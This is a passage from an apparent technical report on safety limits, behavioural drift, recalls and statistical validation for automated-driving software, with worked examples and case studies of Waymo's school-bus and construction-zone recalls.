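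The guard then checks the proposal against five rules. Four of them limit the speed command: the car must not drive into an obstacle on its planned path, exceed the speed limit, run a red light or fail to yield to a pedestrian in front of it. The fifth limits steering at high speed, so that the tyres keep their grip. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance in the style of RSS. The red-light rule starts from the highest speed at which the car could still stop in time:

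v = √(2bd)

Here d is the distance to the stop line and b is the braking rate. If the line is 20 metres away and the car can brake at 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 12.6 m/s. The guard subtracts the car's current speed from this and divides by a constant to get the highest speed command it allows. With a constant of 5 m/s, a car travelling at 15 m/s gets a limit of −0.47, roughly half of full braking. At 10 m/s the limit is 0.53, which still permits moderate throttle.

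At the end of the cycle, the car executes the proposed command unchanged if it satisfies every rule. Otherwise the guard substitutes the nearest permitted command. In the example, if the model had proposed a throttle of 0.3 at 15 m/s, the car would brake at 0.47 and keep the proposed steering. Engineers can trace the correction to the rule that caused it.

In simulations of rare situations, the guard raised the task success rate by 15% and reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. The overall driving score stayed the same.

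Other systems reject the whole path instead of correcting a command. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned planner with a rule-based one, and each proposes a path. A verifier discards any path that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds if everyone else kept the same speed and direction. The software scores the remaining paths for time to collision, progress and comfort, with weights of 7, 5 and 2, and chooses the better one. If the verifier discards both paths, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

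In simulation, each planner alone had 25 at-fault collisions, and the combination had 16. Part of the improvement may come from harder braking, since the planners' own emergency brake slowed the car at only 4.05 m/s². From 15 m/s, the stronger brake stops the car in about 14 metres instead of 28. The emergency stop doesn't have to pass the verifier. That makes sense for a last resort, because the car has to do something, but a hard stop can transfer the risk to the people behind.

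Companies have adopted similar designs. A product brief from the chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) shows an end-to-end model alongside a conventional driving system, with a fallback plan if the model's plan fails the safety guardrails. NVIDIA later described these guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, writes the clear rules of the traffic code, such as stopping at red lights, into its software as "invariants". The software learns the rest from expert drivers. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, predicts that companies without such a framework will have to keep adding code to patch their models, for instance to stop them from copying people who roll through stop signs. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, adds that Aurora's software does not avoid one anticipated collision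 by causing another. This resembles the principle that Gerdes and colleagues at Ford took from the duty of care.

Waymo's checking layer is harder to classify as a fixed limit. It compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic law, and Waymo calls it a "hard backstop". But the layer is itself built with AI techniques such as reinforcement learning, so outsiders could not read it the way they could read a written limit.

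### A supervisor that relaxes a rule

Suryana and colleagues used a layer of written rules for the opposite purpose, to make an overcautious car replan its path. At every time step, their supervisor scores the car's behaviour between 0 and 1 from three points of view. The road authority's score falls as the car moves over the centre line. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds. The driver's score starts to fall once the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. If any score drops below 0.7, the planner looks for a new path.

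The team tested the supervisor in one simulated scenario, with a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 at 11.5 seconds. The planner then found a path through the opposite lane, and the car overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. The planner can temporarily reduce the penalty for entering a prohibited lane.

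This test used a conventional planner, so it does not show how well the supervisor would work with a learned model, although the team designed the supervisor to work with any planner. The scenario also left out the hardest part of overtaking, and Suryana and colleagues concede that their thresholds do not capture judgements such as whether it is safe to pass with oncoming traffic or whether the car can see far enough in hilly country.

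The thresholds also do little to ensure a safe gap when the car passes a cyclist. With the team's constants, the distance part of the cyclist's score is e^(−0.2(8 − d)), where d is the distance in metres. It stays above 0.7 only if the car is at least 6.2 metres away, which is impossible when overtaking on a narrow road. The score barely distinguishes a dangerous pass at 80 centimetres (0.24) from one at 1.5 metres (0.27), the German minimum in towns. The threshold therefore can't serve as a minimum distance, though it can prompt the car to re-evaluate its plan.

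This weakness may have affected a companion study, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025). It compared four options on a road without oncoming traffic: a close pass, a medium one, a wide one and staying behind the cyclist. When all three parties counted equally, the close pass scored highest and staying behind lowest. Under this formula, extra room raises the cyclist's score only a little, while moving further over the line lowers the road authority's score by more.

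Small changes in the weights abruptly changed which path won. The formula penalizes neglect of any party, but for a given set of weights the penalty reduces all four scores by the same factor, so it cannot change which path wins. The team does not say which weights are ethically right and offers the method as a way to make conflicts visible. The method could do that well, but a car that used it to choose a path would still need a separate minimum distance.

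### Tesla's argument against separate rules

Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, thinks that rules of this kind separate considerations that belong together. He gives the example of a puddle in the car's lane. Entering the oncoming lane is usually bad, so a developer could write a rule against it and another against driving through puddles. When the two rules conflict, the right choice depends on whether a car is coming and whether the software can see far enough to know. Elluswamy concludes that the software has to consider the entire scene at once. According to Teslarati, he has called such choices "mini-trolley problems" and said that Tesla's AI can learn the value judgements they involve.

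This is a good argument against writing a rule for every hazard, but fixed limits don't have to specify whether the car should drive through a puddle or leave its lane to avoid it. The model can make that choice, and the limits need only keep the car out of the oncoming lane when it can't see far enough ahead.

Elluswamy's other objection is harder to answer. When one part of the software passes another a summary of the scene, the summary leaves out detail, including how uncertain the measurements were. This affects a guard that reads a list of detected objects. Suppose a cyclist has pulled over and is waving the car past. The model may have learned what the gesture means, but if the guard receives only the position of a cyclist one metre from the planned path, it will block the pass.

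Waymo considers errors by the learned model a more serious risk than overly strict limits. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate and that nobody can hit refresh on a moving car. A car that is wrongly kept from passing loses some time, but one that acts on a hallucinated gap in traffic could kill someone. This difference justifies limits that prevent severe errors, even if they sometimes overrule a better decision.

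### What can stay fixed while the model changes

A developer can retrain the model every month and keep the same fixed limits. Suppose a new release has learned from impatient drivers to pass cyclists at 1.2 metres, down from 1.6. A written minimum of 1.5 metres would keep the gap from shrinking by more than 10 centimetres, even if nobody knows why the model changed.

Engineers can also prove that the code enforcing the limit never accepts a path closer than 1.5 metres to a cyclist's recorded position, without knowing how the model produces its paths.

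But the proof covers only the recorded position. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard takes much of its information from the same network that proposes the command. Retraining that network could change the guard's inputs even if all five rules stayed the same. Similarly, Bagnell says Aurora's rule against leaving the roadway is possible only because the software has a meaningful internal representation of the roadway. Developers therefore need to recheck the inputs to the limit with each release, even if they don't need to recheck the limit itself.

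### When both parts miss the cyclist

Faulty perception is the most dangerous weakness of the arrangement because it can cause the model and the guard to fail together. If the software fails to detect a cyclist, the model may propose a path through the cyclist's position, and the guard will accept it because the road appears empty.

Suppose the model's perception misses one cyclist in 10,000, and a separate detector misses one in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same cyclist only once in 10 million encounters. If the guard instead uses the model's own detections, it adds no protection against a miss, so the rate remains one in 10,000. If the two detectors use the same cameras, the rate would fall in between, since low sun can blind both.

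Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reduce this dependence by using radar to find solid objects that the camera detector does not recognise. Waymo's layer is separate from the software that proposes paths. But Waymo describes a shared foundation model that generates both the paths and the signals for validating them, so some errors may affect the paths and the signals alike.

Much of the simulation evidence excludes perception errors. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) points out that planners on nuPlan, the benchmark used for Mosaic, work with ground-truth perception, meaning the simulator gives them the correct positions of other road users. The drop from 25 collisions to 16 therefore shows that the verifier can catch bad plans, but it doesn't show that the verifier can compensate when the perception system misses a cyclist.

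### Limits that are too tight or too loose

Even with perfect perception, two sensible limits can together leave a car stuck behind a cyclist. Suppose each lane is 3.5 metres wide, the car is 1.9 metres wide, and the cyclist's outer elbow is 1.1 metres from the kerb. A car that stays in its lane can leave the cyclist at most 50 centimetres. If the envelope requires 1.5 metres and forbids crossing the centre line, the car can never overtake, even when there is no oncoming traffic. Several of the Delft interviewees argued against this outcome.

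The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that runtime checks can cause deadlock or abrupt behaviour, and that overly frequent emergency braking can lead to rear-end collisions. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) reports that, across 3,625 simulated scenes, a decision layer more than halved the number with incidents. But each scene lasts five seconds, which is too short to reveal a deadlock such as a car getting stuck behind a cyclist.

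A check can also be too restrictive because it cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studied this outside driving, in a simulated task where a planner had to reach a goal without touching a block. Some filters rejected so many safe actions that the planner failed to reach most goals. A filter with a separately trained representation of safety prevented most contacts, and the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The result comes from a single environment, but it suggests that better information can help a check allow more safe actions without allowing more unsafe ones.

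A loose limit keeps the car moving but leaves most of the ethical choice to the model. If the minimum gap for passing a cyclist is 50 centimetres, retraining could reduce the usual gap from 1.5 metres to 80 centimetres without triggering the guard. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' five rules set no such minimum. Their obstacle rule covers a corridor around the planned path, and the corridor narrows when the model steers around something, so that the guard does not block the manoeuvre. This is sensible for avoiding debris, but the model then largely determines how much room a cyclist gets.

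Developers could specify more of the decision in advance by having the model propose several paths and using published weights to select one. Mosaic already selects paths this way, but it has no separate term for a cyclist's safety or fear. Adding one would require developers to choose its weight, which is the kind of work learning was supposed to avoid, but that work is worth doing when the decision is about who bears a risk.

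### When the limits need to change

An envelope can become outdated just as a trained model can. A minimum passing distance of 1.2 metres would have had to change when Germany introduced its legal minimum in 2020. Other limits need exceptions from the start. A rule that the car must always stop at a red light is wrong when a police officer waves traffic through. Waymo uses a vision language model, which interprets images and text together, to help its cars understand these hand signals. If a developer lets such a model lift the red-light rule, a misread gesture could send the car through the junction, but without an exception the car may block the road at the scene of an accident.

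Changing the limit can also require changes to the model. Suppose a developer has set a minimum distance of 1.5 metres for passing cyclists everywhere and then raises it to 2 metres outside towns, as German law requires. A model that has learned to pass at 1.6 metres will keep proposing that distance, and the guard will reject it on country roads. The car will stay behind cyclists there until the developer retrains the model to propose wider passes or adds a planner that can.

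## How behaviour drifts and how faults are corrected in service

A car can begin to behave wrongly even if its developer changes neither the fixed limits nor the learned model. Traffic, law or social standards may change until the software's behaviour no longer matches what they require, and this growing mismatch is called drift. Automated cars may also influence how other people drive, and developers may then train the software on data from that driving. Developers usually correct drift by retraining the model, but this can cause regressions, in which the new release mishandles situations that the old one handled correctly.

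Developers have to identify why behaviour has drifted because the remedy depends on the cause. More fleet data helps when traffic has changed, does little when the law has changed, and can worsen the drift when cars are learning from traffic that their own driving has influenced.

### Traffic that changes around fixed software

Let x stand for a situation on the road and y for the correct response to it. A developer can then describe traffic as a joint probability:

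P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) is how often situation x occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely response y is to be right in that situation. Either can change while the software stays the same.

Suppose the software mishandles 1 in 100,000 encounters with ordinary bicycles and 1 in 10,000 with cargo bikes, which were rare in its training data. If cargo bikes grow from 1% to 10% of all bicycles, its overall error rate rises from 1.09 to 1.9 per 100,000 encounters, an increase of about 74%, even though it handles each type of bike as well as before.

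The correct response to the same detected movement can change too. For example, if a city opens a cycle route that branches left off a busy street, many cyclists who move towards the middle of the lane will be about to turn, whereas before they were avoiding parked cars. The car should then wait where it used to pass.

Freezing the software does not prevent either kind of drift. It guarantees the same response to the same input, even once that response is wrong. Written rules can also become outdated. For example, if the software measures the passing gap from the centre of a bicycle, it leaves less room beside a wide cargo bike.

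The clearest measurements of ageing come from outside driving. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports that a model trained on old news had 30% higher perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on later months than a model adapted to more recent data. *Drift Happens* (2026) describes a way to look for such decay, in which researchers train one model on all data up to each period, then test every model on every period. A model that does well on its own period and worse on later ones is ageing. An ordinary test, which uses data held back from the training period, can give good results even when the model fails on future data.

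*Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests whether driving software can recognise when traffic differs from its training data. One set of recordings varies the weather, city and time of day. For another, the researchers removed left turns, right turns and very fast driving from the training data and used them as the unfamiliar cases. Because the researchers selected these differences, the tests don't show how quickly a driving model becomes outdated on the same streets.

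### Retraining that breaks an old skill

Suppose a developer runs two releases through the same 100,000 simulated scenarios. The old release fails 100 of them. The new one passes 50 of those but fails 30 that the old one passed.

| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old release passed | 99,870 | 30 |
| Old release failed | 50 | 50 |

If a release repairs 50 of 100 failures but introduces 30 new ones, the total falls by 20%, to 80, and anyone who looks only at the total will miss the regressions. If the repairs concern merging onto motorways and the regressions concern passing cyclists, the release has shifted risk from car occupants to cyclists.

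Regressions arise because a neural network uses many of the same weights for different skills. Training it to merge changes weights that also control overtaking, and if the new data contain few cyclists, the training does little to correct the resulting errors in overtaking them. Researchers call a severe loss of an earlier skill catastrophic forgetting.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, measured such losses in two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. They treated one version of each as the release in service and retrained it on seven groups of recorded situations in turn. They then ran the original and final versions through the same 56 simulated 20-second scenarios. To pass, a planner had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the road, drive in the right direction and make some progress. Before retraining, PlanTF passed 32 scenarios and Diffusion Planner passed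 48.

| What the team retrained | PlanTF: passes lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: passes lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Small added modules | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Added modules, mixing in old samples | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Added modules, with updates steered away from earlier skills | 9 / 3 | 1 / 3 |

Replay, which mixes in old samples, nearly eliminated the losses in Diffusion Planner but gained only two scenarios. Across 24 runs, no method measurably improved on the version in service. The order of training also had a large effect. With only the small modules retrained, Diffusion Planner's driving score fell from 0.823 to 0.318, but it fell only to 0.776 when the team reversed the order of the groups.

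The usual measure of imitation, how accurately a model predicts recorded human paths, was misleading. The retrained PlanTF scored better on it than the original in 6 of 12 runs, but drove worse in all 12 when it controlled the simulated car. On average, its driving in each group of situations was already worse just after it had trained on that group, so forgetting explains only part of the decline.

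Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss, so a developer who retrains on a full archive may avoid the worst of it. The planners received the positions of other road users directly, and the team divided up existing recordings instead of following a fleet over time. The results show that ordinary updates can do serious damage, but not how often commercial updates do.

Forgetting can also affect which objects software recognises. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, tested driving models built from general vision-language models on 1,000 images of rare scenes. After training on driving data, the models kept between 30% and 74% of the original models' ability to name noteworthy objects. One of them, RecogDrive-8B, scored slightly higher than its parent model on questions about traffic (45.5 against 42.4) but much lower on recognising objects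 (41.3 against 55.2). A developer who tested only the traffic questions would have seen an improvement. The test measured image description rather than driving, but a car is unlikely to steer around a rock that its model fails to detect.

More training on the same task can also do harm. In *MindDrive* (2025), extra rounds of reinforcement learning in a simulator cut the share of routes completed successfully from 55.09% to 45.12%, which the paper attributes to forgetting. On recordings of real traffic, *H2C* (2025) reduced forgetting in prediction models by 22.71% on average by replaying a small selection of old samples. All of this evidence comes from simulation, recorded traffic or questions about images, and none of these teams followed cars on public roads through successive releases.

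### Cars that change the traffic they learn from

Waymo's growing reliance on recordings of its own cars can create a loop, which a simple model of imitation shows. Suppose human drivers leave cyclists 1.5 metres on average. Each new release copies the average gap in its training data but, because of some small flaw, falls 5 centimetres short. If a share s of the data comes from automated cars running the previous release, and g is the gap those cars leave, the next release will leave

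(1 − s) · 1.5 + s · g − 0.05

With repeated retraining, the gap approaches 1.5 − 0.05 / (1 − s) metres, where s is the share of the data that automated cars supply. If they supply 20%, the gap settles at about 1.44 metres. If they supply 90%, it approaches 1 metre, shrinking by 33 centimetres over the first ten releases. No single release reduces it by more than 5 centimetres, so a developer who compares each release only with the one before could easily miss the trend.

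The feedback loop gets stronger if human drivers start to imitate the automated cars, because the 1.5 metres in the formula then falls too. People might also adapt in other ways, for example by stepping into the road more often once they learn that automated cars always brake. Simulations like those in *ContinualDrive* cannot test such adaptation, because the other vehicles either replay their recorded paths or follow a fixed formula.

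The model assumes that the software only imitates recorded driving. Waymo's corrected versions of flagged events should weaken the feedback loop, as long as the standard for correcting them comes from outside the loop. A fixed minimum gap would also stop the decline at that minimum. More recordings from the same cars would speed up the decline.

### Laws and expectations that change

Software trained on recordings made before a law changed learns the old law, as with the Berlin passing distances, so someone has to tell the developer about the change. Expectations that no law spells out are harder to track. The American regulator NHTSA is rewriting its voluntary guidance on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), possible chapters cover emergency responders, work zones and laws that differ between places, and the public can comment until July 2027. Developers will have to keep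 cars already in service up to date with the new guidance.

A single incident with no reported injuries can now be enough to prompt a correction. On 20 June 2026 an empty car operated by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene that nobody had closed off with cones, then braked hard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox submitted, lists no injuries and no similar event, yet Zoox recalled the software in all 105 cars. Carscoops (2026) notes that the recall came days after federal regulators told developers to handle emergencies far better. The warning may have influenced the decision, but Zoox had been investigating the event since 22 June.

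### Warning signs

Developers can watch for all these problems by tracking both outcomes, such as crashes and injuries (lagging indicators), and what tends to come before them, such as near misses or following too closely (leading indicators).

Lagging indicators, such as injuries, measure what people care about most, but they are slow to reveal a change. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 cyclists a week. At an invented rate of 3 injuries per million close passes, the fleet would injure a cyclist only about once every 33 weeks, even if every pass were close. If the developer also counted passes under 1.5 metres, and the count rose from 200 to 300 a week, it could detect the change within a week, because chance alone would typically move the count by about 14.

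A leading indicator is useful only if it is related to harm. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of this to the United Nations working group on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the researchers measured how well simple indicators separated crashes from normal driving in SHRP2, an American collection of driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time-to-collision, the time until impact if both vehicles keep their speed, scored 0.832.

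These scores are areas under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.883 means that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Distance may have done better partly because time-to-collision misses some obvious dangers. If two cars are 5 metres apart at the same high speed, the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite.

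An indicator with scores about this good could catch 80% of crashes while also flagging 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 leads to a crash, there would be roughly 25,000 false alarms for each true one, so a score of 88% does not mean that 88% of alarms would be correct. Developers can still compare the overall rate of alarms before and after a release. However, SHRP2 recorded human drivers, and an automated car may crash for reasons unrelated to following distance. Neither indicator measures the gap beside a cyclist, so developers need separate indicators for the people outside the car.

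### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. The rule puts children's safety ahead of everyone else's time. It is simple enough for a developer to write down, but Waymo's cars repeatedly broke it in 2025 and 2026.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains how the fault arose. The software already included features to keep the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. By Waymo's account, this was a regression caused by the prediction update, with no change in the stated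 priority between children and traffic flow.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. In Atlanta, a video showed a Waymo car driving around a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The Austin school district then checked the cameras on its buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes the district's assistant police chief as saying that none of the bus drivers had reported the problem. The district counted 20 violations since the first week of classes in August. If any of them happened before the August release reached the cars, the new prediction method cannot have caused them all.

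On 30 October Waymo decided to correct the software outside its normal schedule. Between 5 and 17 November it installed the new version in stages, so that the cars no longer prioritised keeping out of the way over staying stopped. Waymo decided on 2 December to formally recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on 10 December, listing 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend service while children were boarding and leaving buses, but Waymo refused. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Koopman quotes the company's reply that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers. That is a strong argument for running the service in general, but it doesn't show that the cars were safe around school buses, where they had a known fault. Pausing for a few hours on school days would also have kept most of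 the benefit.

Violations continued after the fix. School Transportation News reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, the car sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A rule that the car must stay put until its own sensors no longer detect the signals might have prevented this error, but better prediction would not have.

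Five human drivers also passed that bus, four before the Waymo car and one after it. The last driver may have been following the Waymo car's example, but the other four could not have been. This supports Waymo's comparison with human drivers up to a point. However, a faulty release can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cars, while a human driver's mistake is confined to that driver.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and quotes Waymo as saying it had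 received no citations since March.

The majority is clear evidence that the first fix did not end the problem. It doesn't prove the fix was useless, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the later period may have been longer. To compare the two periods, outsiders would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. It was still unclear a year later whether the update was adequate.

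### Remote recall, staged release and rollback

In the United States, a recall is a formal declaration that a product has a safety defect, with a plan to remedy it. The remedy can be a software update that doesn't require a workshop visit. Tesla carried out its rolling-stop recall with a new software release, and every affected Waymo car had the school-bus update three weeks before the company filed its recall. The filing still matters because it puts the fault, its cause and the dates on public record.

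On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the errors to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June, and had updated all 3,871 affected vehicles by 29 June.

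These restrictions are often the fastest remedy, since a developer can narrow the operational design domain before correcting the software. On 20 April an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). But a month later another empty car drove onto a flooded road during a storm. Waymo then suspended service more widely, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo told AJC (2026) that the flooding in Atlanta had come before any official flash-flood advisory, so a restriction that depended on an advisory would have come too late.

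In a staged release, the developer installs new software in a few cars first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a bad release, but a small first stage may not reveal a rare fault. If a release mishandles one stopped school bus in 500, and each car meets one a day, 30 cars would have only a 34% chance of showing the fault within a week, while 300 cars would have a 98.5% chance. During the school holidays, neither group would reveal the fault. Waymo's faulty release was dated 20 August and reached most of the fleet in mid-September, yet the first event Waymo linked to the fault came on 22 September. A larger first stage finds faults sooner but exposes more people to them, and those people have not agreed to take part in a trial.

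Rollback means reinstalling an earlier release. It suits regressions, because the developer already has a version without the fault. Waymo could have considered it for the school-bus problem, but wrote a correction instead. Rollback also undoes every improvement in the newer release. In the example with 100,000 scenarios, it would remove the 30 regressions but bring back 50 old failures. That could still be the better choice if the regressions endanger children and the old failures only cause delays. The developer has to compare how often each situation occurs and how severe the harm would be, which requires the same value judgements as planning a manoeuvre.

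Rollback cannot remove a fault that earlier releases share. Waymo's construction-zone and flood recalls both cover software going back to March 2022, so reverting to a recent release would not have fixed either fault. Rollback does not help against drift either, because an older release is likely to fit current traffic and law even less well.

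## Testing a new version before release

Recalls and rollbacks come after a faulty release has put people at risk, so developers try to find faults before release. The simplest test is to drive the new version on real roads and count the crashes. This works reasonably well for common collisions, but measuring the rate of deaths takes far more driving than any single release is likely to get.

### How many miles a release would need

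Suppose a release causes deaths at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is

e^(−λn)

If a given rate would make such a clean record less than 5% likely, the record rules out that rate with 95% confidence. The limit lies where e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λn = 3.0. After n miles without a death, the highest rate that remains plausible is therefore

λ = 3 / n

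*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied an equivalent formula to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

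This is the best case, because a single death, even one that another driver caused, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than people takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving it. The human rate also changes in the meantime. It has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73.

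Goodall had published a similar table in 2014, based on crash data from 2009 and a stricter confidence level of 99%. It gave 725,000 miles without any crash, or 300 million without a fatal one. Google's cars had driven about 435,000 miles by then, with test drivers ready to intervene.

Fleets are much larger now, but the miles have to be counted separately for each new release. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new release every six weeks collects 24 million miles on each version. If nobody dies in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate is 3 divided by 24 million, or 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than eleven times the human rate that RAND used. A release could therefore be several times as deadly as human drivers and still finish its six weeks without a death.

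These figures are close to Waymo's. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 50 million miles a quarter, or about 3.8 million a week, which over six weeks gives a limit of 13 per 100 million miles. The six-week interval is an assumption, since Waymo publishes no release schedule. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) reports that the company wants to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Tesla has driven far less, with 380,000 unsupervised miles in total by July 2026, according to Electrek.

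| Driving without a death | Miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's unsupervised total, July 2026 | 380,000 | 790 | 720 |
| Six weeks at 4 million miles a week | 24 million | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| Six weeks with five times as many cars | 120 million | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| RAND's requirement | 275 million | 1.09 | 1 |

Even the larger fleet would need to run one version for about 14 weeks. A company could freeze its software for that long, but it would have to leave known faults unfixed while it collected statistics about them.

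Injury crashes reveal a difference much sooner because they are far more common. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 15 per 4 million miles. If a new release drove 4 million miles in its first week and had only three, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because drivers with the human rate would have three or fewer in about one week in 5,000. *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (CleanTechnica, 2026) reports that Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in Atlanta was statistically significant after 5.4 million miles.

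A developer deciding whether to replace one release with another needs to compare the two releases directly. If the old release is already far safer than human drivers, the new one could be worse than the old one and still be much safer than humans. Waymo's cars average 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or 16 in 24 million miles. If a new release raised that rate by 20%, the expected number would be 19, but chance alone typically moves such a count by about 4. Detecting the increase reliably would take roughly 250 million miles, nearly as many as Waymo's cars have ever driven without a human driver.

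The numbers are even smaller for a single group of road users. At Waymo's average rate, a release would be expected to have about 0.8 crashes that injure a cyclist over 24 million miles. If the company investigated only after three such crashes, it would have a 57% chance of not investigating a release that tripled the danger to cyclists.

### Carrying evidence over from an earlier release

The statistical evidence for a new version would be much stronger if it included miles driven by earlier releases. Whether those miles should count depends on what has changed. A developer who has only reworded a message on the passenger screen can reasonably keep the whole record. But retraining the network that plans every manoeuvre could, in the worst case, change the driving so much that the earlier record no longer applies.

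Conservative Bayesian inference is a careful way to treat the cases in between. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate before the evidence comes in, and few people could defend such a detailed opinion. The conservative method requires only one or two statements that an assessor is willing to defend. Among the priors that fit those statements, it uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

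Suppose an assessor is 95% sure, from past driving, that the old release causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 90% sure that the new release is no more dangerous. If both beliefs are true, the new release also meets that limit. The chance that at least one belief is false is highest if they are never false together, in which case it is 15% (5% plus 10%). The assessor can therefore be at least 85% sure that the new release meets the limit before it has driven any miles.

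The new release then drives 24 million miles without a death. To see how much this helps, call the limit a, the number of miles n, the initial confidence θ, and let b be a higher rate that the developer would like to rule out. The most pessimistic prior puts the whole 85% exactly at a and the remaining 15% just above b. The confidence that the true rate is no higher than b becomes

θe^(−an) / (θe^(−an) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn))

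| Claim about the new release | Confidence after 24 million miles |
|---|---|
| No more than the human rate (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 85% |
| No more than twice the human rate | 88% |
| No more than ten times the human rate | 98% |

The clean record is good evidence that the release is not disastrously unsafe. It adds no support for the claim people care about most, that the release is at least as safe as a human driver, because the pessimistic prior allows for a rate too slightly above the limit for 24 million miles to reveal. A less pessimistic prior would give the claim more support, but the developer would have to defend that prior. Nearly all the confidence in the new release comes from the old release and from the belief that the change did no harm.

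That belief therefore needs its own evidence. Waymo's August 2025 release made some cars drive past stopped school buses, which shows that a change to one function can do harm in a situation its designers were not thinking about. A developer could count how many earlier releases were worse than their predecessors, although this would miss any regressions that nobody noticed. The type of change also matters. When engineers add a rule at the bottom of a rulebook, they can prove that every existing preference still holds. No comparable proof is available for a retrained end-to-end model, so its developers should start with less confidence and run more tests. The availability of such proofs is an advantage of specifying behaviour in writing, and it applies to updates as much as to the first version.

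The assumption can also hold overall but fail for a particular group. For example, a release that prevents ten injuries to passengers but causes two more to cyclists still reduces total injuries.

Companies reuse evidence from earlier versions. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) explain that Waymo combines tests of the new version with road data from earlier approved versions that remain "behaviorally relevant". They accept that the two kinds of data can justify different degrees of confidence. They don't publish the rule for deciding when old data stop being relevant, though the strength of the evidence for a new release would depend largely on that rule.

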